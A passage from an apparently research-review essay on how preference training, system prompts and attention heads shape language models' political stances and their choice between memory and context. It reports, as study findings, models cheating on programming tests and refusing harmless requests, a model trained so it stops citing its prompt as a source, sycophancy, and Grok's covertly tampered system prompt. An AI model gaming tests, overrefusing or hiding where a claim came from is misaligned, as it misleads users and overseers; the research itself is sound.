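| Death penalty | +0.30 / +0.81 | +0.16 / +0.50 |

The models' views on abortion had changed least under PPO and SimPO with ordinary data, but they changed most here. Neutral answers about abortion fell by at least 85 percentage points in both models, so at least 85% of each model's answers must have been neutral before this training. A neutral stance can be steady while nothing in the training favours a side, then change almost completely when something does. It also has more room to change than support that starts at 50%, which can rise by only 50 points.

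Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards others. That describes Qwen fairly well on climate change and immigration, but not Llama, whose opposition to climate action rose by more than its support did.

PPO barely moved the WildChat-trained models, and the paper attributes this to the penalty for diverging from the starting model. But PPO did move the Alpaca-trained models. When training favored opposition, opposition to climate action rose by 0.42 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, both more than under DPO. (The paper prints identical drifts for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, so at least one set must be a mistake.) The penalty was presumably the same in both cases, so it can't be the whole explanation. PPO learns only from responses the model itself generates, and a model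 that nearly always declines to take sides generates few opposing answers for PPO to reinforce.

The comparison between algorithms has another weakness. The researchers used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, so DPO took much larger steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that DPO became popular only after practitioners found that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller drifts to its margin, but changing the margin made little difference, as one would expect if the low learning rate were responsible instead.

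Dataset size also matters. If the UltraFeedback results come from the same WildChat-trained Llama, PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 with this ordinary data and by only 0.05 with data that always favoured support. UltraFeedback has about six times as many pairs, so that run was much longer. A wide difference between the two responses in a pair clearly helped DPO, but these results don't show that PPO or SimPO needed one.

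### Mixing two groups' opinions

Real training data contains both sides of many questions, in unequal amounts. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the proportions. They used American survey questions on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. These included 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divided college graduates from people with a high school education or less, and 104 that divided evangelical Protestants from everyone else.

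Liu and colleagues made the training data from half of the questions in each set, the *covered* questions, using a language model to turn each into 25 reworded versions. They used the other half, the *uncovered* questions, only for testing. They built 11 versions of the training data, in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points.

They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B in five sequences. One used SFT alone, and the others followed it with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. Unless the experiment required otherwise, every stage before the last used an even mixture. The result is an agreement score:

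agreement = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

*Amplification* is the amount by which the agreement score exceeds the majority's share of the training data. For example, when 60% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, Llama chose it 72% of the time after SFT, an amplification of 12 points. When 80% gave the answer common among college graduates, the agreement score was 97%, an amplification of 17 points.

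The next table averages the published amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, in percentage points.

| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and sequence. It persisted when the researchers mixed in five times as many general knowledge questions and when they started with models that already had ordinary post-training.

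Despite the negative figures for uncovered questions, the models did generalize to them from the questions they had seen. Their answers moved towards the majority as its share rose from 30% to 70%, then stopped changing much. Their lean on these new questions was weaker than the lean in the data.

### Why the majority gains

Part of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored the answers. SFT reaches its lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. A model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. But the agreement score counts only the most likely answer, so this model would score 100%.

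DPO can change the probabilities themselves. By the formula above, with the researchers' setting of β = 0.1, a 60–40 split would push an evenly divided model to about 98%. No model went that far, but the prediction fits what Liu and colleagues found when they scored the full probabilities. Amplification shrank for every sequence, most of all for SFT alone, but did not disappear.

With GRPO, the model generates eight answers, and a randomly chosen group's answer earns the reward. If all eight are the same, they earn about the same reward and the model has little to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why GRPO had so little effect after DPO, which had already made the models' answers more uniform.

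When the model reasoned before answering, its agreement score moved close to the proportions in the data. The score still rose with the majority's share, so reasoning reduced the amplification but did not stop the model from learning a preference.

When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the result usually reversed too, and models trained on mostly Democratic answers tended to choose Republican ones. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, which option number to choose, so they may not have learned opinions at all. The experiments still show how training responds to conflicting examples.

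### Removing a preference

Liu and colleagues also gave Llama preferences of different strengths for one party's answers and tried to remove them. A second round of SFT reliably removed them. From every starting point, the model became neutral when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic.

DPO on an even mixture left the model close to where it had started. The formula predicts this, because the odds stay the same when *p* is 0.5. DPO shifts the model relative to its starting point, while SFT trains it toward the same target wherever it starts. Making a strongly Republican model neutral with DPO therefore required mostly Democratic new data.

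Combining DPO and GRPO after SFT made the preference even harder to remove. With DPO followed by GRPO, 4 of Llama's 11 starting models, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo's did not become neutral under any mixture. This sequence also exaggerated the new data least, so how much a method exaggerates new data is a poor predictor of how well it preserves an old preference.

### Equal scores, unequal robustness

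Liu and colleagues tested whether training history matters when models reach the same final score. They trained 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, starting with SFT on data that was entirely Republican, evenly mixed or entirely Democratic, followed by one or two further stages. They then pushed each model towards the other party's answers in five ways.

The table covers the two-stage models that ended up leaning Democratic, defined as an agreement score above 0.6. It shows the share of answers that flipped from the Democratic majority's to the Republican majority's. The models always gave their most likely answer, so random variation can't have caused the flips.

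| Lean after the first stage | Models | Opinion attributed to others | Instruction to switch | Steering | Halving the last stage's changes | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15 | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 20 | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 8 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |

An instruction to ignore the question and give the Republican option flipped 39% of answers when the first stage had left the model neutral, but only 14% when that stage had made it lean Democratic. Qwen and OLMo also followed such instructions more often after a neutral first stage. All the models in the table leaned Democratic at the end, so a survey of their answers alone would not have shown this difference.

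One reason is that the agreement score doesn't measure how much more probable one answer is than the other. A model that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.55 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99. If an instruction multiplies the odds of the Republican answer by 10, only the first model switches. The final scores were also only roughly equal, because any score above 0.6 counted as Democratic.

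But the bottom row doesn't fit the idea that more training in one direction makes a view more robust. Models that had first leaned Republican resisted the instruction best, even though it pushed them back towards their earlier view. They also flipped most when the researchers halved the weight changes from the last stage, which suggests that this stage hadn't removed the Republican preference. A model's view can therefore be very robust to instructions but fragile when somebody edits its weights.

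Liu and colleagues conclude that a clear lean after the first stage makes a model more stable under prompts. One-sided training may instead have taught the models to ignore the prompt. All of them began as base models and were trained on only one narrow task in the first stage. If the same question always has the same answer, a model can learn to produce that answer whatever else the prompt contains. That would explain the 2% in the bottom row, but the result would then show a lost ability to follow instructions rather than a firmly held opinion.

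The second-stage method also mattered more than the paper suggests. Among the models in the first two rows, when the second stage was another round of SFT, the instruction flipped 19% after a neutral first stage and 14% after a Democratic one. When the second stage was DPO, it flipped 59% and 14%. Most of the gap between 39% and 14% therefore comes from models that went through DPO or GRPO.

The same instruction flipped more answers on uncovered questions: about 57% after a neutral first stage and 25% after a Democratic one, compared with 39% and 14% on covered questions. This is evidence that examples about a particular question make the answer to it harder to change. However, each figure combines the answers to 100 survey questions, so the study can't show whether answers about abortion, say, were harder to change than answers about gun control.

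### Evidence from Gemini

The models in both studies were small by current standards. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) made a similar comparison with commercial models. The researchers applied SFT with Gemini's own data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared the results with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

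The two versions scored similarly on a range of safety tests, including measures of how often a model chose wrongly in a dilemma, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones or cheated on a programming task. The researchers had expected later training to matter more, and caution that results may differ for other model families.

The result agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding on ordinary preference data. It shows that the later stages added little, but the comparison did not include the pretrained models without SFT, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. The tests also concerned safety, so they don't show where Gemini's political stances come from.

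A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, looked for the training examples responsible for particular habits, such as Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, with either the original responses or new ones written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The doubt about the year appeared only with Gemini's responses.

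About 7% of the prompts led to responses that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to just those prompts with OLMo's removed the habit, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The model apparently also learned it from Gemini's other responses.

Even if a developer deleted every training example about euthanasia, a model might still infer how to answer questions about it from responses on other subjects. Liu and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. They took teacher models with opposing preferences and trained new models on their answers to general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on average, and the new models' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points on covered questions.

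### Why fine-tuned models vary more by topic

Moore and colleagues found that Llama 3's consistency varied more between topics after post-training. None of these experiments repeated that test, so any explanation of the finding based on them is an inference.

The simplest explanation is still that post-training makes answers more confident on every topic, as the survey results suggested. Suppose a base model supports one policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 on two questions, and another policy with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. On the inconsistency scale from the first section, the first policy scores 0.04 and the second 0.07. If post-training raises the odds of every answer to the fifth power, the first pair of probabilities becomes 0.999 and 0.99, and its score falls to 0.03. The second pair becomes 0.88 and 0.12, and its score rises to 0.30.

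Training treated both policies identically in this example, but a small difference between them became a large one. The formula shows that DPO can sharpen answers in this way, and Liu and colleagues found evidence of this sharpening in models trained on an even mixture. The models' confidence in individual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.25 after SFT alone and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, although neither kind of model favoured a party overall. This explanation requires the base model to have already leaned slightly, which fits the leanings Ceron and colleagues found in OLMo 3 before post-training.

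Post-training may also affect topics differently. SFT responses can be supportive on one subject and evasive on another, and preference optimization moved the stance on climate change further than on abortion. Ceron and colleagues found that post-training text is more one-sided than pretraining text, so it could make a model's stance more consistent on topics that it covers well and from one side. On topics with few examples, the stance would depend more on what the model had learned elsewhere. The difference between covered and uncovered questions supports this, though only with artificial data.

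Refusals could also widen the differences in consistency between topics. If a model learns to decline some questions about euthanasia and answer others, its responses will vary even if it never changes sides. This effect is more plausible in surveys that allow free text or neutral answers than in Moore and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, which the models rarely avoided.

Differences in training history are a less likely cause, because Liu and colleagues linked them to robustness rather than consistency. They could help explain why a user can argue a model out of one position more easily than another. For example, a developer might establish a stance on one topic early in post-training and a stance on another only in the last stage. The two stances could still look equally firm in a survey.

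Researchers could separate these explanations with OLMo 3, whose developers have released the data and a checkpoint for each stage. They would ask every checkpoint the same set of reworded questions on many topics and record the probability of each answer. If general sharpening is responsible, the base model's slight leanings on each question should predict which topics later become inconsistent. If the content of post-training is responsible, the number of examples on each topic and the positions they take should be better predictors than those leanings.

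## System prompts in experiments and deployed assistants

Unlike post-training, a system prompt doesn't change a model's weights. It can reverse an answer by changing the context, and removing the prompt restores the old answer. Training still matters because developers use it to teach assistants how much authority to give each part of the context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the most authority to OpenAI's instructions, then to those of the developer who built the application, then to the user's.

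An operator can use the system prompt to tell a model what to say about a topic, to give it a character with particular views, or to keep it neutral. With different system prompts, the same model could support a car ban, oppose it as a conservative radio host, or decline to take sides.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon a claim from the system prompt when a user challenges it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) describes an attempt to train a model to treat any claim in its prompt as something it already knew.

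The experiment started with Qwen3 8B and about 1,000 false claims, with roughly 500 synthetic documents for each. Every document followed a system prompt that contained its claim in a labelled field. In one example, the claim was that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, and the document was an essay mourning it. The model was trained to predict the document but not the field. With so many different claims, it could do well by learning a general habit of writing as though whatever is in the field were true.

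The researchers also included true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the field as a sign that a claim was false. They added ordinary requests in which the field was empty or irrelevant, and the model had to answer these as it had before training.

They then tested the model on claims that were not in its training. Their *belief rate* is the share of answers that act on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source, either in the reply or in the reasoning before it. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model sometimes went along with a false claim, but it nearly always said that the claim came from the prompt.

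The researchers used harder questions to test how far a claim affected the model's other answers. When the prompt said that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, they asked for a travel itinerary suited to the capital's altitude, the name of North America's highest national capital, and its estimated elevation. For comparison, they trained 25 other models, each on 10,000 documents about a single claim. The model with the prompt drew implications and made estimates from most kinds of claim nearly as often as the single-claim models did. In practical tasks such as the itinerary, it cited the prompt much more often.

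The model did worst on claims about events after its training text ended, even though it had learned nothing that contradicted those claims. The paper's explanation is that a model with no knowledge of an event attributes the claim to the prompt.

In the challenge, a user asked whether the claim was accurate, objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model maintained the claim throughout in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. A further round of training with GRPO, which rewarded the model for using claims without citing the prompt, raised this to 55%. The single-claim models maintained their claims more often than either trained version. A conversation counted only if the model also endorsed the claim in its first reply, so the original model may have rejected most of the claims immediately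 rather than giving way under pressure.

The study doesn't test why models abandoned claims in the prompt more easily than claims in their weights. One likely reason is that each single-claim model had learned from thousands of documents supporting its claim, while the prompted model had one sentence and invented the rest. The prompted model's weights also still contained the true version, so a user who mentioned reliable sources was referring to something the model had already learned.

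Evidence from inside the model only partly supports this. The researchers decoded the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". After the GRPO training, the more of these words a claim produced, the less often the model stood by it when challenged (a rank correlation of −0.37). Before that training the two were unrelated (0.03), so lingering signs of disbelief can't explain why the model backed down in so many conversations at that stage.

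The high belief rates may also overstate what the training achieved. A larger Qwen model with 27 billion parameters acted on about 90% of the claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the prompt rather than treating the claims as knowledge. The GRPO reward could have taught the smaller model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing anything else. The experiments also tested only claims about facts. A prompt that tells a model to support assisted dying doesn't give it a false fact to reason from, so these results don't show how such an instruction would affect the model's views on related policies.

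### Assigned characters and political stances

For stances, researchers more often give the model a character. *Political Plasticity* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. One system prompt has the model answer as a political consultant with left-wing or right-wing positions. Another contains a sentence stating the left-wing or right-wing position on each of several topics. A third method puts questions about four topics in the user's message. The paper measures the difference in how often the left-wing and right-wing versions answer "yes". In one check, it reverses the meaning of the questions to rule out a general tendency to agree.

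That measure averages over questions, so a character that changed every answer about taxes and none about abortion would get the same score as one that changed half its answers on each topic. *Don't Change My View* (2025) calls it an open question whether anyone can reliably guide a model to a consistent ideology. It adds that a provider could still try, for example with a system prompt that favours conservative Christian values, which might affect what the model says about abortion.

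Most of the evidence on individual topics comes from parts of the prompt other than the system prompt. *Templated or fully synthetic?* tested GPT-5.4 mini on six topics. When a user asked it to write in support of one side, it generally complied. When the user asked for information or an opinion and only hinted at a side, the answers moved towards that side, but the model's own leaning on the topic limited how far they moved. On military conflicts, for instance, it consistently leaned against whoever had started the operation. An explicit instruction could therefore produce text that a hint could not, although an essay written on request is weak evidence of which side the model would take by default.

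*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) placed arguments for or against a claim in the prompt. Answers generally shifted in the direction of the argument but stayed rigid on claims about pornography and child abuse. The paper attributes this rigidity to safety training but doesn't compare models with and without that training. Pretraining could explain the child abuse result equally well, since almost no text defends child abuse. Opinion on pornography is much more divided, so rigid answers there are better evidence for safety training.

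None of these experiments assigned a model one character across many topics and reported how far its view on each topic moved from its starting point. Without the starting point, it is hard to tell whether the character failed to change the model's view or the model already agreed with the character. Liu and colleagues did control the starting point and found that an instruction's effect depended on the model's training history, but they did not compare topics.

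### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Deployed assistants provide a rougher test, because companies sometimes change a system prompt while millions of people are using the model. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One of these conversations began with a question about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

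xAI explained that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI reversed it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too, and that it has since published Grok's system prompts.

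The instruction was about a different topic but affected answers about baseball. A system prompt comes before every question in a conversation, so its effects can extend beyond the subject it mentions.

The July changes to Grok's instructions were deliberate. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and by 6 July Grok was under instructions to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reports that the prompt was changed on 7 July and that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk objected and promised to fix the answer by morning. The public radio station WUSF (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's.

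*The New York Times* tested Grok more systematically by repeating questions from an ideology survey after successive updates. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

Accounts of that last finding differ. The Decoder reports that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which suggests that the updates did not change those views. But the newspaper itself wrote that the answers *moved* left, and heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports the same. If so, Grok's answers on abortion were not robust and changed in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted.

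The May incident is good evidence that a prompt can change a model's behaviour, since xAI traced the replies to one edit and reversed it. The July results are harder to interpret because an update can change the weights or the search tools as well as the prompt, and a single survey answer may differ from the last one by chance. The Decoder attributes most of the changes to simple prompt edits, but that wouldn't explain why economic and social answers went in different directions.

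The instruction may be part of the reason. "Politically incorrect" doesn't name a policy, so its effect on each topic depends on what the model has learned to associate with the phrase. Pretraining may also have given Grok firmer views on civil rights than on taxes, as the training text that Ceron and colleagues examined would suggest. But this would more easily explain why some answers didn't change than why others moved left. Researchers could narrow the possibilities by running one version of Grok with each published prompt and asking every question many times.

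### Developers' rules for contested topics

Other companies use system prompts and training to keep their assistants from taking sides. Their published rules are direct evidence that developers want models to handle some topics differently from others.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes two ways the company influences how Claude discusses politics. In the system prompt on its website, Claude.ai, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to use neutral terms. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also used reinforcement learning to reward responses that match a list of character traits. One trait allows Claude to offer opinions in general, but not on controversial subjects such as abortion, gun control, immigration and social justice.

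Anthropic also wants Claude to represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". A model that followed this rule could endorse equal pay but set out both sides on euthanasia. The rule could produce a difference between topics much like the one in the surveys, even if pretraining had given the model equally stable views on both.

This doesn't fully explain why Llama 3 switched sides on euthanasia in Moore and colleagues' study. Llama comes from a different developer, and a neutrality rule should produce neutral answers, not contradictory ones. But the study's questions asked for a yes or no. A model that has learned to discuss euthanasia without taking a side hasn't learned which answer to choose, so the question's wording may determine its answer.

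To test Claude's neutrality, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approached a topic from opposite sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether either was a refusal. The table gives the published figures.

| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
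|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% | not stated | not stated |
| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude.ai's | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude.ai's | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% | not stated | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to show the behaviour the test measures, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic warns that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may come partly from the prompt. However, Gemini scored highly without one.

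GPT-5 also graded a sample of the replies and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. They disagreed most about Llama 4's replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

A high score on Anthropic's test is not evidence of a stable stance, because a model that argues equally well for whichever side the user names would do well on it. The same model would do badly on VAL-Bench, a test by Gupta and colleagues that also uses pairs of opposed prompts but gives higher scores to models that keep one position.

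OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. The test counts a reply as biased if the model presents a political opinion as its own, covers one side selectively, amplifies or dismisses the user's politics, or refuses without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models scored as high as 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3). GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare in replies to neutral questions and moderate in replies to charged ones, and strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

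OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. That figure covers all replies, including those about recipes and code, so it doesn't show how often political replies are biased. Neither company publishes results for individual topics, so the evaluations can't show whether neutrality is more stable on abortion than on immigration.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like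 to hear it.

Under this rule, a newspaper could deploy a version of GPT that argues for conservative positions on immigration. A survey of that assistant would find a firm stance that OpenAI never trained into the weights. But a user who only mentions being conservative should get the same objective answer as anyone else. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. For example, GPT's stance on abortion followed users' politics in the audit of assistants.

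Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the spec's order of authority fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. He contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. The two approaches could generalise differently, because a rule that names abortion might not affect answers about a new controversy, while a trained disposition to be fair might. Neither company's evaluation compares the two approaches.

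### When a neutral answer looks like a stable view

The surveys showed that a model that always stays neutral scores as perfectly consistent. Its flip rate is also zero, because it never takes a side to switch from. Some studies treat neutrality as the right answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, for example, set a target of 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale for abortion and Catalan independence, on the grounds that neither question has a widely accepted answer.

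Models that give the same neutral answers can differ greatly when they have to choose a side. Suppose two models each give 100 balanced answers about euthanasia. A survey that allowed neutral answers would score them the same. When researchers then require a choice, the first model supports legalisation 95 times and the second 50 times. The first had a leaning that it did not express, while the second may have had none.

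*PoliticsBench* found that models rarely took a stance on plain political statements but committed themselves more in multi-turn role-play scenarios. For example, every model came to disapprove of teaching gender theory to elementary school pupils. Most still tended to argue both sides in their reasoning and settle on a compromise.

Role-play might reveal a stance the model had withheld or create a new one. Grok and one version of Qwen took strong positions from the first stage, but other models became more committed as the scenario went on. The paper suggests that deeper immersion in the role may explain this shift, in which case some of the later answers reflect the character rather than the model's own views. But the models' broader political tendencies stayed fairly stable throughout, which is easier to explain if the scenarios drew on existing leanings.

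The choice of system prompt also affects what a survey measures. Anthropic's rules apply on its own platforms, and customers who build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values. A researcher who queries Claude without a system prompt is therefore testing a different assistant from the one on Claude.ai. To find the source of Claude's neutrality, researchers could ask the same questions with the deployed prompt, without it, and with an instruction to choose a side. If the neutral answers disappear without the prompt, the prompt was producing them. If they remain until Claude is told to choose a side, the neutrality comes from training, and the forced answers give some indication of which way the model leans.

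## Studies of how models choose between memory and context

Researchers can trace a conflict between the context and learned knowledge through the layers of an open model, and change its computations to find out which parts determine the answer.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. This list is the *residual stream*, a running internal state for each token, and every layer adds to it:

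new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

An *attention head* brings in information from earlier tokens. Some of its weights determine which tokens it attends to, and others determine what it takes from them. A *feed-forward block* works on one token at a time and often supplies associations learned in training, such as the link between France and Paris. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

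*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) recounts that many researchers think feed-forward blocks store a model's facts. Augenstein describes experiments that cast doubt on this view, because removing most feed-forward neurons hardly changed the models' predictions. Attention weights may hold some of the knowledge too.

### One conflict, step by step

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues gave models a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital of France. They switched off parts of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1,200 attention heads, and measured how the probability of its answer changed.

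Early feed-forward blocks add stored information to the state at "France". Attention heads then carry the question to the final token. In the second half of the network, some heads retrieve "Paris" from the state at "France", while others copy "Rome" from the false sentence.

The false sentence gave the model a wrong answer, but also another mention of the country from which to recall the right one. When the model was answering from memory, blocking the final token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking its attention to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less likely.

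Jin and colleagues also put a true sentence before the false one. GPT-2 XL then gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 may also have been copying when it kept its answer with a supporting passage in its context.

Recall and copying both add to the scores of possible next words. Suppose recall adds 3 to the score of "Paris", copying adds 4 to the score of "Rome", and no other word is in contention:

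probability of "Rome" = e⁴ / (e³ + e⁴) = 73%

If the model has learned the fact more strongly and recall adds 6, the same copying signal gives "Rome" a probability of only 12%. Copying would have to add more than 6 for "Rome" to become the more likely answer. This would explain why documents override a model's recall of popular facts less often than its recall of obscure ones.

### Memory heads and context heads

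Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for individual attention heads that favoured either the true answer or a false one given in the prompt. They paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts. For each head in Pythia 1.4B, they calculated how much its output raised the score of the true capital relative to the false one.

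One head in layer 15 strongly favoured the true capital. Without any intervention, the model gave the false capital 26% of the time and the true one 43%. When the researchers multiplied part of this head's calculation by −0.7, the model gave the false capital 86.2% of the time and the true one 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution, which is a stronger intervention than switching the head off. Strengthening the head raised the share of true capitals only to about 50%, perhaps because recall also depends on the feed-forward blocks.

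The head mostly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same intervention to a wider range of facts, including which company developed a product, the model gave fewer true answers and fewer false ones. The head helps with places but does not control whether the model relies on memory in general.

Jin and colleagues switched off groups of attention heads. *Memory heads* promote the model's stored answer, and *context heads* promote the document's answer. Across eight models, switching off context heads led the models to answer from memory 93.7% of the time, up from 49.7%. Switching off memory heads led them to answer from the document 88.8% of the time, up from 50.3%. Instructions were much less dependable. Telling GPT-2 XL to use its memory reduced its use of memory from 59.2% to 12.5%.

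The attention heads that Jin and colleagues had chosen using capital cities also affected answers about other facts. In Llama 2 7B, switching off the context heads raised the use of memory for official languages from 18.8% to 73.7%. But Jin and colleagues ran all their controlled tests on facts about countries and places, and they warned that the heads might have other functions.

### When one head does both jobs

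Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role depends on the text in front of it. They gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, either one false sentence or a coherent paragraph supporting the same falsehood. They then picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. After a paragraph, removing two of those four had the opposite effect, lowering the probability by 0.17 and 0.13. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition a head whose removal helps the false answer is a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

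Removing heads also damaged ordinary recall. When Li and colleagues applied Jin and colleagues' method to Gemma, the model's accuracy on questions about book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, even when nothing in the prompt contradicted the answer. Removing more heads did not always help more. With a false paragraph in the prompt, removing one head raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to at most 0.12, and removing three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

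A toy transformer with two layers and one attention head in each shows how this can happen. The first head records which word came before each word. The second uses that record to copy from the context, but it also recalls stored facts. Without the first head, the second can only recall. A researcher who classed both as context heads and removed them would therefore eliminate the recall of stored facts along with the copying.

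In this toy model, the stored answer wins when

e^(attention to the subject) × strength of recall > e^(attention to the copied word) × strength of copying

Doubling the strength of recall has the same effect as raising the attention score for the subject by ln 2, or 0.69. A fairly small change in that score can therefore outweigh a large difference in how well the model learned the fact.

Li and colleagues' own method runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few selected attention heads, and the second adds scaled versions of those outputs to the same heads. When the prompt contained false paragraphs, the method raised Gemma's average accuracy across six kinds of fact from 0.2% to 73.4%. Most of the true answers were therefore still recoverable, even though the false paragraphs had almost completely replaced them in Gemma's output.

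Whether a model answers from memory or context also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models. Qwen3 14B never gave the true capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. It gave the true capital 95.0% of the time when the question was replaced by the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the country varied. The same false statement came first in both prompts.

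Inserting an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question also changed the models' answers. It raised Pythia 2.8B's use of the false capital from 29% to 93%, but lowered it in many Qwen and Ministral models. Testing with a single prompt format therefore can't show how firmly a model holds a fact.

Fouilhé and colleagues also read the residual stream at each layer as though that layer were the last, a method called the *logit lens*. In every family of models, a clear preference for one answer appeared only in the second half of the network. This agrees with what Jin and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL.

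### When a user's opinion overrides an answer

In studies of sycophancy, the competing answer comes from the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared a model's internal states on the same question with and without a user's opinion, and found the layer where its predictions differed most. It then swapped the states at that layer to test whether doing so could suppress or induce agreement with the user. This method can show where in the network the override happens, but not which attention heads are responsible.

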